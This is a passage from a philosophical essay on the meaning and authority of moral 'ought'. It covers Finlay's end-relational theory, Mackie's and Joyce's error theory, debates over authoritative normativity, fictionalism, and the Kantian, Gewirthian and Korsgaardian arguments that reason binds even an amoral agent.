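We stop giving a fugitive advice, as with Foot's traveller, if he turns out not to have the end it serves. Finlay's harder case is the remark that a man called Grover ought to brush his teeth more often, which we keep making even if we learn that he does not care about his health.

Part of Finlay's explanation is that the definitions do not mention what the agent wants. In order that Max evades arrest, he ought to take the best way out, whether or not he wants to get away. Similarly, it can be true of the man who does not care about other people that, in order that their possessions be safe, he ought not to steal. Finlay can therefore accept Foot's observation that we do not take back the moral "should" for such a man, which looked like the most awkward fact for the conditional reading, and still hold that the "should" concerns an end.

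But it doesn't explain why anyone would bother to tell a man that his action is bad for an end he doesn't care about, or how he would know which end the speaker meant. Finlay draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people communicate more than their words literally mean. Speakers usually leave out only what their hearers can supply. Someone may have just mentioned the end, or it may be obvious from a thing's function, as when we say how a guide dog ought to behave. Without such clues, the hearer assumes that the end is one that everyone present shares and cares about at that moment. A speaker who doesn't state the end therefore talks as if the hearer shared it.

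When the speaker and hearer both know that the hearer doesn't care about the end, talking as if he did puts pressure on him. A parent who announces "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" to a child who has just belched knows that this isn't true, and is demanding that the child make it true. Finlay thinks that a moral "ought" works in much the same way, as a demand that the hearer care about the end and act accordingly.

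Gregory (2015), in a review of the book also titled *Confusion of Tongues*, compares this to telling someone who is kicking a photocopier that they have to log in first to make it scan. The sentence describes how the machine works, and the speaker uses it to recommend logging in. Chrisman, in another review with the same title, explains why stating the end would spoil the effect in the moral case. If someone tells Max that he ought to turn himself in, the bare sentence puts moral pressure on him. If the speaker adds "in order to do what is morally right", Max can agree and keep running.

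On this account, a speaker who says "You ought not to steal" tells all three hearers something true. The caring man may only need reminding. For the indifferent man, the sentence is also a demand, which may work if he cares what people think of him. It could work on the factory machine only if its makers built it to respond to demands. Finlay has therefore described how people sometimes get others to care about something without proving anything to them, but he has not given the speaker a new argument.

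Gregory's main worry is that the theory is about moral speech, while much of what needs explaining is moral thought. A woman who concludes that she ought to live differently is not putting pressure on anybody, yet we expect her behaviour to change. Gregory reports Finlay's reply that such effects have counterparts in thought, since a person can think sarcastically as well as speak sarcastically, but doubts that this is enough. Finlay can add that people usually think about how to promote ends they already have, so a new conclusion about the means would naturally change what they do. This seems right if the woman realises that she has been neglecting friends she loves, but it's less convincing if her thinking seems to change what she cares about.

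Finlay may have described a possible language rather than ours. He admits in a footnote that he has shown only that people *could* use an "ought" about ends in all these ways, not that they do. Most people do not think they are talking about means and ends when they call torture wrong. Finlay answers that what we mean by our words can differ from what we think we mean. That is true of many words, since people use "the" correctly without being able to define it. But his account of moral pressure also requires hearers to notice that the speaker has omitted an end, so he has to credit them with an intuitive grasp of a rule that most of them would reject if they heard it stated. Dowell (2020), in *Finlay's Methodology*, argues that his definitions cannot be correct as accounts of what the words mean, and that he would do better to defend them in some other way.

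Russell Blackford makes a related complaint in his review of Finlay's *Confusion of Tongues* in The Philosophers' Magazine. He likes the theory for sentences about good hammers, but he points out that it counts ordinary moral judgments as true by attributing a serious mistake to the people who make them, many of whom believe on reflection that their judgments are true absolutely. The theory also makes some shocking sentences true. If Saddam Hussein had told his planners that they ought to use chemical weapons on the Kurds, he might have been right relative to his ends. Finlay then has to explain how someone who denies this disagrees with Saddam, since the two are talking about different ends.

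### From "ought" to "is"

Hume complained in the *Treatise* that writers on morality reason about what is and is not the case, and then suddenly start to say what ought to be. He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, and he asked them to explain how it could follow from such different statements. Finlay points out that Hume never asserted that no "ought" follows from an "is", though people often credit him with proving it. Finlay reads the passage as a challenge to explain "ought" in other terms, which his end-relational theory attempts to meet. If claims about what someone ought to do are claims about what is likely given some outcome, they are already claims about what is the case.

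Luke Muehlhauser answers Hume more plainly in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), an essay for the online forum Less Wrong. Suppose someone says that if you want to lose weight, you ought to eat fewer calories than you burn. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that doing so will fulfil your desire to lose weight, or at least make this more likely. He adds that people usually drop the "if" and just tell you to eat less and exercise more.

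Muehlhauser's translation is easier to follow than Finlay's, but it leaves out the comparison with other options. Mingling and using the back door each make Max more likely to escape than standing still does, so on Muehlhauser's version Max ought to do both, which is impossible. On Finlay's version, he ought only to use the back door. Muehlhauser could fix this by adding that the action promotes the end better than the alternatives do.

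A larger difference is that Finlay looks for one meaning of "ought" that takes different ends, while Muehlhauser thinks people use moral words in many different ways. He compares this to the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The answer is yes if "sound" means vibrations in the air and no if it means an experience, so there is nothing left to argue about once the speaker has chosen a meaning. The neuroscientist Sam Harris uses "better" to mean whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, and in that sense the facts can settle which of two societies is better. The theologian William Lane Craig uses "ought" to mean what a just and loving God approves of. Muehlhauser does not believe in God, so he thinks nothing fits this definition. Other speakers may only be expressing a feeling or giving an order.

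One reader objected in the comments that people often argue usefully about whether an act is moral, and even change their minds, without defining their terms. He wanted to know what competent English speakers mean by "moral", and felt that being asked for a definition did not help. Muehlhauser answered that such conversations would go much better if people defined their terms first. This may be good advice for a debate, but the reader's point still has force, because people who argue about abortion for an hour seem to have a common subject before anyone defines anything, and Finlay at least tries to say what that subject is.

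Neither of them derives an "ought" from the facts until someone supplies an end. The facts about theft imply that nobody ought to steal if people are to keep what they own, but not that anyone should want people to keep what they own.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore raised a different difficulty in 1903. Anyone who knows that a man is unmarried and still asks whether he is a bachelor has not understood the word. But someone who knows that something is pleasant can still ask whether it is good without misunderstanding either word. Moore thought this question stays open whatever non-moral description replaces "pleasant", and concluded that no such description gives the meaning of "good". Evers notes that the same argument could apply to "ought".

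Finlay replies that the question is no longer open once we state the end. If an act is the one most likely to result in Max's escape, Finlay can't conceive of how it could fail to be what Max ought to do in order to escape, unless some other end of Max's is involved. Someone can also judge that a murderer who wants to escape detection ought to use poison without approving of poison at all. This counts against the objection that the definition leaves out the approval that "ought" expresses.

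In the moral case, the question may still feel open because the speaker has not stated the end. Someone who asks "It would make people happiest, but ought we to do it?" may be wondering whether doing it would be fair. Chrisman suggests another explanation on Finlay's behalf, that we wrongly think moral claims don't concern any particular end.

Muehlhauser replies to Moore that if a speaker has said what he means by "good" for the purposes of a discussion, it is out of place to ask whether something that fits his definition is good. That is fair, but Moore was asking about what the word already means. For ordinary usage, Muehlhauser follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that what we value is too complicated to sum up in a phrase like "maximise pleasure". Any short description omits something we care about, so we can always sensibly ask whether a thing that fits it is good.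 That would explain Moore's observation without requiring us to accept his conclusion. But nobody has written out the full description, so nobody can check whether we could still sensibly ask the question if we had it.

### Which end a moral "ought" is about

Much depends on which end moral speakers leave unstated. Utilitarians would say it is the greatest well-being, counting everyone equally. On a Kantian version, it is being able to will the principle of one's action as a universal law. Finlay thinks each view is appealing because it explains why we ought to do particular things, but that neither covers every case, possibly because it is a mistake to define morality by a single end.

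He himself suggests that a morality is a social institution in which people are expected to have certain ends. When a speaker doesn't state an end, members of the society can tell from this and from the subject that the speaker means one of those ends. If someone says that citizens ought not to condone torture by their government, we easily supply the end that innocent people should not suffer. Sometimes the hearer cannot identify the end. A parent who says "You ought to eat your veggies!" may mean only that eating them serves some important end.

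It is hard to identify the shared end behind the sentence about stealing. If the end is that people feel secure in what they own, a theft that nobody notices does not undermine it, though most people would still call the theft wrong. If the end is the greatest total well-being, the sentence is false whenever the thief gains more than the owner loses and there are no other effects. If the end is that nobody steals, the sentence is trivially true. One could combine several ends, but would then have to say how much each counts.

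Muehlhauser thinks we can't find the answer by introspection, and suspects that no one has stated a definition of "ought" that matches what they intuitively mean by it. He distinguishes two approaches. The "austere" approach asks speakers for a definition and then consults the facts. The "empathic" approach would study the mental processes behind their moral questions to find out what they are really asking. In 2011 he said the details of the empathic approach were still unknown. If he is right about introspection, speaker and hearer may each assume they share an end that neither could describe.

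It would be easier to say that the end is doing what is morally right, which is how Chrisman reports that Finlay's book reads "Max ought to turn himself in". This end is always available, but describing it takes the kind of word that the theory is meant to explain. If "morally right" just means "what one morally ought to do", the definition is circular. According to Blackford, Finlay acknowledges, again in a footnote, that he has not dealt with "right" and "wrong" and that these words may not all fit his theory.

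Chrisman has a further worry about this end. Helping the needy is part of living morally, not a way of causing it, and each makes the other more likely. But we think Max ought to help the needy because he ought to live morally, and not the other way round. Probability does not seem to explain why the justification runs in only one direction.

Some moral claims concern ultimate ends, which we do not want for the sake of anything else. "Suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" does not seem to be about a means. Finlay suggests that the end may be what the sentence itself recommends, so that the full version is that, in order that innocent people not suffer, they ought not to suffer. This is trivially true, but he points out that people often say trivial things for a purpose, as in "A fact is a fact", and the purpose here is to demand that the hearer care. His proposal fits the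 feeling that it is pointless to keep arguing with someone who denies that hurting people is wrong.

This proposal makes far too many claims true. Chrisman observes that "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" would be true on the same grounds, because given that Max counts grass, it is certain that he counts grass. Finlay can say that we reject the sentence because we reject the demand. But most of us think that the sentence about suffering is correct and the sentence about grass is not, and on this proposal the only difference between them is what we care about.

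Evers's main objection to Finlay's theory concerns cases involving several ends. It seems that someone ought to do something if and only if their reasons on balance favour doing it. Probability gives us a natural way to compare reasons that serve the same end. If you want to pocket a ball in pool, you have a reason to chalk your cue because chalk stops it from slipping, and the reason is stronger the more the chalk improves your chances. But a reason to keep a promise and a reason to help someone serve different ends, and it's hard to see how we could use probability to compare their strength. Evers concludes that the account of the weight of reasons that fits Finlay's theory most naturally cannot explain why what someone ought to do is what their reasons on balance favour.

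Finlay thinks that we usually settle such conflicts by bringing in some further end. If Max is torn between his freedom and his duty, he may ask which choice he would regret least. Finlay also imagines an extreme case in which the mythical king Cepheus has only two ends, saving his kingdom and saving his daughter, and cannot do both. If Cepheus asks himself, "Which ought I to choose?", the theory implies that his question has no intelligible meaning, because there is no third end for the "ought" to concern. Finlay accepts this, but says that Cepheus can still decide what to do, and that someone with so few ends would hardly be human. Many people would still think that Cepheus was asking a real question and might get the answer wrong.

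## The view that moral language claims an authority nothing has

Finlay's theory makes many moral claims true, but he has to hold that people who call an act simply wrong are really talking about its relation to some end. Error theorists think these people mean what they seem to mean, and that what they say is untrue. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who introduced the term "error theory", gave the best-known defence of this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

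Mackie's argument starts with what moral judgments mean. He held that people who make them claim to point to something both objective and prescriptive. Something is objective if it is part of the world whether or not anyone values or chooses it, and prescriptive, in Mackie's sense, if it gives people a reason to act that does not depend on what they want. He then argued that nothing is both. "You ought not to steal" is therefore untrue of all three hearers, including the man who cares about other people. His concern for others does give him a reason not to steal, but a person who tells him he ought not to steal is claiming that he would have a reason whatever he cared about.

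Mackie supported the first step by pointing out that the main tradition of European moral philosophy has treated values as objective and prescriptive. Plato thought that philosopher-kings could be trusted with unchecked power because knowing what is good would by itself make them pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called happiness "an end absolutely prescribed by reason". Philosophers' views are rather indirect evidence of what ordinary people mean by "wrong", though Mackie thought that ordinary speakers make the same claim.

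The English philosopher R. M. Hare doubted that there was anything to dispute. He imagined one world that has values in its fabric and another in which those values have vanished, while people in both go on caring about the same things. He could see no difference between the two worlds. Mackie replied that they differ in how people come to care about something new. If there were objective values, the indifferent man could acquire a concern for other people's property merely by finding something out. Without them, he has to develop a new feeling, which puts Mackie close to Hume on persuasion.

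His main argument for the second step is that objective values would be very strange. A fact that gave every agent a reason, whatever they wanted, would be unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect it. He also argued from disagreement. Moral codes vary widely between societies, and he thought this is because people approve of the way of life they take part in, not because some societies perceive moral facts better than others.

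The argument from disagreement is the weaker of the two, since people also disagree about what caused the First World War and nobody concludes that it had no cause. The argument from strangeness is harder to dismiss, but one reply compares moral reasons with reasons for belief. Someone with overwhelming evidence that he is ill seems to have a reason to believe it, even if he would much rather not. If we accept reasons of that sort, moral reasons may not be so strange. Some error theorists answer that moral reasons differ from reasons for belief, and others are sceptical about reasons for belief too, which is a hard position to accept.

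Mackie accepted that value judgments can be true relative to a standard. Given a definite standard for apples, how well an apple meets it is a matter of fact, and he allowed that the same holds in morals. He denied only that a moral standard has any further authority over people who do not accept it.

### Rules that apply and rules that give reasons

Richard Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, shows how people could talk fluently about right and wrong every day and never say anything true. The Polynesian word *tapu* implied a kind of pollution that could pass from objects to people by contact, and that certain rituals could remove. The islanders agreed about which acts were tapu, but no act was, because there is no such pollution. Similarly, European chemists of the eighteenth century could point to any flame and say that phlogiston was escaping, but there is no substance that combustible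 things store and then release when they burn.

Not every false belief does this much damage. People long thought that water was an element, and we do not conclude that there was no water. Joyce therefore distinguishes beliefs that are "non-negotiable" parts of a concept, and suggests a test for them. Suppose we meet a people whose word resembles our "phlogiston", but who deny that the stuff comes out of burning things. If this would be enough for us to refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston", the belief they reject is non-negotiable. An argument for an error theory then goes as follows:

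- Conceptual step: something is F if and only if it is P, Q and R.
- Substantive step: nothing is P, Q and R, so nothing is F.

In the moral case, the non-negotiable belief is supposedly that moral rules have authority. Joyce states this more carefully than Mackie did. He calls a rule that merely applies to people, as Foot's rules of etiquette do, a weak categorical imperative. For example, if guards drag a man into a gladiatorial arena and he fights foul, he has broken the rules of combat, but he may have had no reason to keep them. A strong categorical imperative would also give him a reason. Joyce holds that morality needs strong ones, because when we condemn a murderer, we are not content to say only that people who already accept morality may talk this way.

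Joyce then argues there are no strong categorical imperatives. On his account, a person has a reason to do something only if a better-informed, clearer-thinking version of himself would want him to do it. This improved version's desires still depend on the person's actual desires and dispositions, which differ from person to person. An improved version of the indifferent man might still want him to steal. Anyone who rejects this account of reasons, as Kantians and many realists do, can accept everything Joyce says about meaning and still think moral claims are true.

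Joyce has since widened his case. In his 2024 book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, he criticises both Mackie and his own earlier work for relying too heavily on one or two master arguments, according to Moberger and Olson's *How to Argue for the Error Theory* (2025). Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds three independent arguments in the book. The first presupposes that the world contains only physical facts, the second is that moral intuitions are unreliable, and the third is that moral facts would require a kind of responsibility that nobody has. Jaquet rejects all three. None of them helps much in choosing between error theory and the conditional reading, because that choice still depends on whether moral claims imply authority.

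### Whether "authoritative" means anything definite

Philosophers now usually draw Joyce's distinction as one between formal and authoritative normativity. *The Varieties of Normativity* counts any standard a person can meet or fall short of as formally normative, including the rules of chess and the standards of beauty at the Miss America pageant. Someone can flout these without making any sort of mistake. Ignoring an authoritative standard is a mistake, and the usual candidates for such standards are prudence and morality. Baker, the paper's author, admits that this description suggests the contrast without defining it. Philosophers who try to define it tend to use another word of the same kind, such as "important", or to stress that authoritative norms *really* tell you what to do.

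McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, imagine that Jacob has written rules for his treehouse, including one that visitors must speak in rhyme. According to the rules, a visitor who spoke in prose ought to have rhymed, but most people feel that this doesn't settle what he "really and truly" ought to have done. The phrase "really and truly" doesn't explain that feeling. A surface that is really flat is near the top of a scale of flatness, but there is no such scale for "ought". The word "reason" doesn't help either, since a lawyer can give you legal reasons without implying anything about what you ought to do in the end.

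McPherson's own solution is to explain the authoritative "ought" by its role in deliberation. You might conclude that morality requires you to stay and help someone, while prudence favors taking the money and running. You then ask what, given all this, you ought to do. The authoritative "ought" is the one suited to settling that question. More exactly, it gives the standard for success in the activity of choosing non-arbitrarily, as opposed to choosing by, for example, tossing a coin.

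McPherson and Plunkett then raise a problem for this approach. "Arbitrary" is vague, and each way of making it precise gives a slightly different "ought". Other accounts of authority might capture the original feeling just as well but conflict with each other, with one favouring what is best for everyone and another what is best for the agent. McPherson and Plunkett call this possibility Discord. They don't endorse it, but they argue that it should be taken seriously. If Discord is true, "Everyone really ought not to steal" has no single meaning, and an error theorist has to show that it is untrue on each of the best readings.

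Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, would drop the notion of authority. They think reasons of etiquette and moral reasons both bear on what to do but differ in weight, just as a cent and a dollar are both money but differ in value. Morality also differs from the Mafia's code because the code gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it, while moral reasons are reasons for everyone. They argue that these two differences make a special kind of normativity unnecessary.

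This would remove some obscure vocabulary, but it doesn't protect morality from Mackie's argument. An error theorist can make the same argument without the word "authoritative", by saying that moral claims imply that everyone has a reason to comply, but not everyone has one. Howard and Laskowski assume that moral reasons are reasons for everyone, which the error theorist denies.

### Part of the meaning, or only a common belief

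Finlay, a former error theorist, still agrees with Mackie and Joyce in *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008) that nothing has authority over every agent. But he rejects their claim that such authority is part of what moral language means. He argues that the evidence does not show that people assume this authority when they make moral judgments, and that even if everyone did, the assumption would not be part of what their words mean.

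Part of Joyce's evidence is that we condemn the murderer Charles Manson without asking what he cared about. Finlay answers that this shows only that our judgment is not relative to Manson's ends, and that it could still be relative to ours. We can agree that an apple is bad without thinking that this gives the apple a reason to be different. Joyce also argues that blaming people means holding that they ignored reasons they had. But we don't usually blame people who ignore reasons of prudence, and Finlay suggests that we blame people for what their acts reveal about their character.

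Arguments between people with different basic values look like better evidence for Joyce, since people would not really disagree if each were talking about their own ends. Finlay replies that such arguments are less common than philosophers suppose. Opponents of abortion usually try to show that a fetus is an innocent person, because they assume the other side already thinks it wrong to kill innocent people. Once people are sure they share no basic values with their listener, many give up, and those who go on may be applying the kind of pressure Finlay describes elsewhere. Finlay is probably right about how common these arguments are, but rare uses can still reveal what a word means, just as weight and mass are different even though people on Earth seldom need to distinguish them.

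Finlay's second argument uses an analogy with motion. An ancient sailor sees two ships, one at anchor and the other adrift, and says that the first has stayed still and the second has moved. He might insist that motion is absolute and not relative to any point of reference. We would still think his statement about the ships was true, because he judges that things have moved by noticing that they have changed position relative to something else. Finlay thinks that people likewise judge acts wrong by noticing that they frustrate certain ends or violate certain standards, whatever theory they hold about wrongness. Witches are different, because people who called a woman a witch were looking for magical powers, which no woman had.

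Joyce had already considered motion in 2001. He thought that we can give up absolute motion and still talk about ships much as before, but that our ordinary concept of moral rightness is "completely undermined" without its absolute character. His 2011 reply to Finlay appeared with Finlay's rejoinder, *Errors upon Errors*. In the reply, Joyce imagines a judge at the Nuremberg trials who begins his condemnation of the Nazis with "According to our standards". People would want the judge to remove the phrase. Joyce thinks it shifts attention from what the defendants did to the feelings of the people judging them.

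Finlay agrees that the judge has said too little, because adding the phrase cancels the demand that a condemnation normally expresses. But he denies that the judge's speech follows from his theory. If the end in question is general human wellbeing, the judge is talking about what the Nazis did to human wellbeing, not about anybody's standards. The acts were wrong in relation to that end no matter what standards anyone held, so the judge can truthfully tell the defendants that they did wrong "irrespective of one's moral standards".

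A defendant could accept all of this and still ask why human wellbeing should matter to him. Joyce thinks that by calling the acts wrong, the judge has already claimed that this question has an answer. Finlay thinks the judge has demanded that the defendant care about human wellbeing. They agree that no answer would hold for every defendant, so they disagree only about what the judge meant.

Finlay's best argument concerns Fred West, an English serial killer. Suppose West had no reason of any kind not to commit his crimes. If "wrong" implied authority as "witch" implies magic, we would have to conclude that his crimes were not wrong, and hardly anyone would. Joyce finds it odd to call a murder morally unacceptable and then add that the murderer had no reason to refrain. Finlay replies that people are uncomfortable saying the second part even on its own, and that Joyce's own theory of reasons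 commits him to saying it about some murderers. This reply seems strong but not quite conclusive, since perhaps people go on calling West's crimes wrong because they cannot bring themselves to believe that he had no reason to stop. Experiments on how ordinary speakers judge such people may help test this possibility.

The two sides may also be closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Finlay grants that some speakers want or assume more authority than there is, most of all in cases like Nuremberg, and that a restricted error theory might apply to some of their claims. Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, argues that Mackie never thought that every moral judgment involves a claim to objective values. If so, Mackie and Finlay differ mainly about how many moral judgments involve such a claim.

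### How to talk after accepting error theory

Someone who accepts error theory can no longer sincerely assert that stealing is wrong. She can report that her neighbours think it wrong, as an anthropologist can report that islanders considered an act tapu. This doesn't commit her to thinking that people are entitled to steal, because she has stopped believing in moral entitlements too. She can still hate theft, point out that it makes people's lives worse, and vote for more police.

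Philosophers call the question of what an error theorist should do with moral language the "Now What?" problem. Abolitionists recommend dropping it, as doctors dropped talk of bodily humours. Conservationists recommend keeping real moral beliefs, even though error theory implies that they are false. According to *Morality*, Morris's (2025) review of Joyce's 2024 book, most error theorists want morality to keep its role in people's lives.

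Joyce is one of them, and he recommends fictionalism. The fictionalist thinks and talks in moral terms without believing them, much as a person absorbed in a film responds to the story while knowing it isn't real. She remembers that morality is a fiction when she is doing philosophy, but otherwise rarely thinks about that. Joyce says that thinking and talking in moral terms stops her from deliberating endlessly and shows other people that she is loyal to her society's values. He says it also protects her against weakness of will, since a person who treats stealing as out of the question will not talk herself into it when tempted.

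Morris doubts that the protection would last. The fictionalist knows that she keeps her moral rules because they are useful, and Joyce wants her to revise any rule that stops being useful. When she badly wants to break a rule, she has a strong motive to remember this. Finlay objects instead that if moral talk can serve its purpose without anyone believing in authority, then perhaps its purpose was never only to refer to authority, and the fictionalist's claims may be true.

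Morris also questions whether morality does more good than harm. He cites a study by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee of how much people in different countries emphasise morality in daily life. Attitudes were less favourable to violence than average in eight of the ten countries that emphasised morality least, and more favourable than average in seven of the ten that emphasised it most. Data from twenty countries can't establish that morality causes these attitudes, and Morris does not claim to have proved that it is harmful. But he is right that Joyce needs evidence that it is beneficial.

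A speaker could instead keep the moral words for means-end claims, as Foot proposed, but state the end each time. She could tell all three hearers, truthfully and without pretense, that people ought not to steal if they are to feel secure in what they own. But she would no longer imply that the indifferent man or the machine has a reason to comply.

Arguments would change too. Two people who disagree about a tax would have to find out whether they expect different effects or want different things. If they want different things, they would have to bargain, or one would have to get the other to care about something new. They would also have to name their ends, which is hard even for stealing.

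If Finlay is right, most of our moral claims are already about ends, and the reform would mainly remove the pressure that comes from leaving the end unstated. On Joyce's view, it would replace morality with something else. The judge at Nuremberg could still describe what the defendants had done to millions of people, call it wrong in relation to human wellbeing, and sentence them to hang, but he could not tell them that they had a reason to stop regardless of what they cared about.

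## The view that reason binds every agent to morality

Moral rationalists think the judge at Nuremberg could have told the defendants that they had a reason to stop, whatever they cared about. They agree with error theorists that calling an act wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to do it, but they think everyone does have such a reason. On their view, a thief who plans carefully and never gets caught is still making a mistake. Smith attributes this view to Kant, who he says grounds the reason in the rational capacities people have as agents.

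Rationalists can accept that a good argument would not make everyone honest, because people often ignore reasons they have. The mere existence of a clever villain therefore does not refute their view. A more serious threat would be a villain in whom we could find no mistake without first assuming that villainy is a mistake. This is why philosophers have taken an interest in psychopaths.

### Kant and the lying promise

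Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it covers both the act and its purpose. In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. His maxim is to make a false promise to get money when he is short of it.

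To apply the test, the man imagines that everyone in need routinely does this. Lenders would know, and Kant says they would only laugh at such promises. The man is then supposed to find that he cannot will this world along with his own plan. John Stuart Mill complained that this shows no contradiction, only consequences that nobody would choose. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares several ways of answering Mill.

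The contradiction might be logical. If everyone made false promises, promising would die out, so the man would be imagining a world in which people constantly make promises even though promising no longer exists. But this reading fails for violence. Korsgaard considers a mother who kills a baby that cries at night more than most, to get enough sleep. A world in which every such mother did this would be horrible, but we can easily conceive of it, because killing does not depend on a practice that could die out. Other readers think the lie conflicts with the natural purpose of promises, but a liar may not care what promises are for.

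Korsgaard thinks the contradiction is practical. The man relies on the hypothetical imperative "if you want ready cash, make a false promise." This imperative is false in the world he is trying to will, because nobody there lends money on a promise. He therefore wills a means to his end and also wills the conditions that would make it useless. On this reading, the test forbids actions that work only because most people don't do them. Stealing fails it too, since a thief wants to keep what he takes, and he couldn't if everyone stole. The factory machine has the same difficulty if it needs its steel to stay in the yard until the furnace is ready.

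Korsgaard admits that her reading handles some cases badly. A man who kills for revenge, for example, wants only an immediate result, and he would get it even if all vengeful people killed.

Kant applies a different version of the test to someone who never helps others. A world without help is conceivable, but he thinks no rational agent could will it. *About the Groundwork* explains this by saying that every agent necessarily has his own happiness as an end, while Korsgaard suggests that the end might be the will's general effectiveness in getting things done. Either way, the argument assumes that the agent might need help, and a sufficiently powerful machine might not.

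Even where the test works well, a consistent egoist can answer as Foot's burglar would. The contradiction arises only if he tries to will his maxim for everyone, and he does not want to. Korsgaard stresses that Kant does not claim immoral conduct is itself contradictory. The test shows how to conform to the categorical imperative, and Kant needs another argument to show why a rational agent must conform to it.

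That argument starts from the claim that, when we decide what to do, we have to think of ourselves as free to act on a desire or not. A free will must still act on some principle, but nothing outside it can impose one. Kant concludes that its only law is to choose principles that could be laws. Korsgaard later conceded that this does not settle whom the law has to cover. An egoist also follows a law, one that covers his whole life. He has to keep his promises to others only if his law must cover every rational being.

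If Kant is right, a highly rational amoralist could apply the test correctly and would know that he was making an exception of himself. Making that exception would be a mistake, but it need not interfere with any of his plans.

### Gewirth's argument from the needs of agents

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that the egoist commits himself to other people's rights simply by acting. He set out the argument in his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* goes through it in detail. Gewirth called his method "dialectically necessary", meaning that each step is a claim any agent has to accept from his own point of view. A burglar would have to reason like this:

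1. I am acting for a purpose, so I think the purpose is good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving.
2. I can't expect to achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so these are necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people ought not to take them from me, so I have a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

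Freedom here means controlling one's actions by unforced choice. Well-being includes life and health, and also not being a victim of theft or broken promises. The burglar is therefore violating a right that he has to claim for himself. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth explains that the burglar is at first only protecting his own interests, and that his claim becomes a moral one only at the last step of the argument.

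Strictly speaking, the conclusion is that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have these rights. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes no practical difference, because people have no better guide to what they ought to do than what logic compels them to accept.

The egoist should refuse the fourth step. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) presents Gewirth's defence of that step as a proof by contradiction. If the burglar denies that other people ought to leave his freedom alone, he must accept that they may take it away, and so that it is permissible for him not to have it. This contradicts his earlier claim that he must have it.

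The "must" in the third step expresses only what the agent needs. If two travellers in a desert reach the last bottle of water together, each must have it to survive, and each can fight for it without thinking that the other is wrong to fight back. Either can deny that the other has a duty to let go without being content to die of thirst. Gewirth's defenders reply that no agent can find it acceptable to lose something that all his purposes depend on. That seems true, but a person can find a loss unacceptable and resist it without thinking that others have a duty to spare him from it.

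Suppose the egoist does claim a right, because interference would damage his interests. He can agree that his victims' interests give them equally good grounds for demanding that he leave them alone, but this doesn't yet give him a reason to comply.

Critics have also attacked the fifth step. *Reason and Morality*, a critique that shares its title with Gewirth's book, objects that an agent might base his claim on something rarer than agency, such as exceptional ability, and so deny that most people have the right.

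Gewirth has a better reply. Someone who based his right on exceptional ability would have to give it up if he turned out to be ordinary, although he would need his freedom just as much. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) adds that prudence requires an agent to identify with the role of an agent in general, not only with his present projects. This suits human beings, whose purposes change, but the factory machine has less reason to think of itself that way because its purpose will never change.

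If Gewirth is right, every amoralist contradicts himself, and a highly rational one would see this once someone explained the argument to him. An amoralist who fiercely defended his own life, but never thought that anyone wronged him by attacking it, would be evidence against the argument.

### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything at all

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. A violinist who wants to stay up late and practise may decide that this desire is a reason because she is a musician. Being a musician is then what Korsgaard calls a "practical identity", a description under which someone values herself. People have many such identities, and an egoist values himself as someone who looks after his own interests.

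The violinist might have taken up medicine instead, so she can also ask why being a musician should matter. Korsgaard answers that the violinist needs some practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons to do anything. She has this need because she is a human being who reflects on her desires, whatever else she is. So if she treats her music as a source of reasons, she must also value the humanity that makes it one. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity.

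An egoist could object at this step that the violinist also needs oxygen but doesn't value it for its own sake. Korsgaard can reply that oxygen only keeps the violinist alive, while her capacity to choose makes the music valuable to her. But the source of a thing's status need not have that status itself, just as an election makes someone president without being a president.

Korsgaard has since re-examined this part of the argument. She now distinguishes treating humanity as a valuable property from treating ourselves as beings whose claims count. She also says that we regard our ends as good because they are good for us, and that in this sense other animals are ends too.

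The step to other people is harder, because Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone requires the violinist to admit only that your humanity gives *you* reasons, as hers gives her reasons. She returns to the objection in *The origin of value and the scope of obligation*, a later lecture in the same book, and answers that reasons cannot be private. She takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that any language must in principle be possible to share, because otherwise nothing would count as using its words wrongly. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons.

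Korsgaard imagines someone tormenting a stranger, who asks him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think his own tormentor had a reason to stop. If he would have this claim on others just because he is a person, then his victim has the same claim on him. She thinks he can escape this conclusion only by hearing the victim's words as mere noise.

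This seems too quick, because Wittgenstein's argument may show that other people must be able to understand my reasons, but not that they must act on them. A chess player can understand perfectly well why her opponent wants to protect his king, and use that understanding to attack it. Korsgaard makes a better point about resentment, which is that an egoist who resents being tormented does seem to think his tormentor has a reason to stop. To be consistent, he would have to hate the pain and fight back without ever feeling wronged. Few people could live like that, though an agent with alien ends might find it easy.

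*Why Be Moral?* (Himmelmann and Louden, 2015) summarises a different worry, raised by David Sussman. Sussman suspects that an agent who acted only on reasons everyone could share would have no character that the agent could recognise as their own.

If Korsgaard is right, a highly rational amoralist who cares about his projects and thinks hard about why they matter will find that he can't defend them while treating other people as worthless. Her argument doesn't cover an agent that never reflects on its desires. The factory machine may be such an agent, if it can't consider whether running the factory is worth doing.

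### Smith's claim that rational agents would agree

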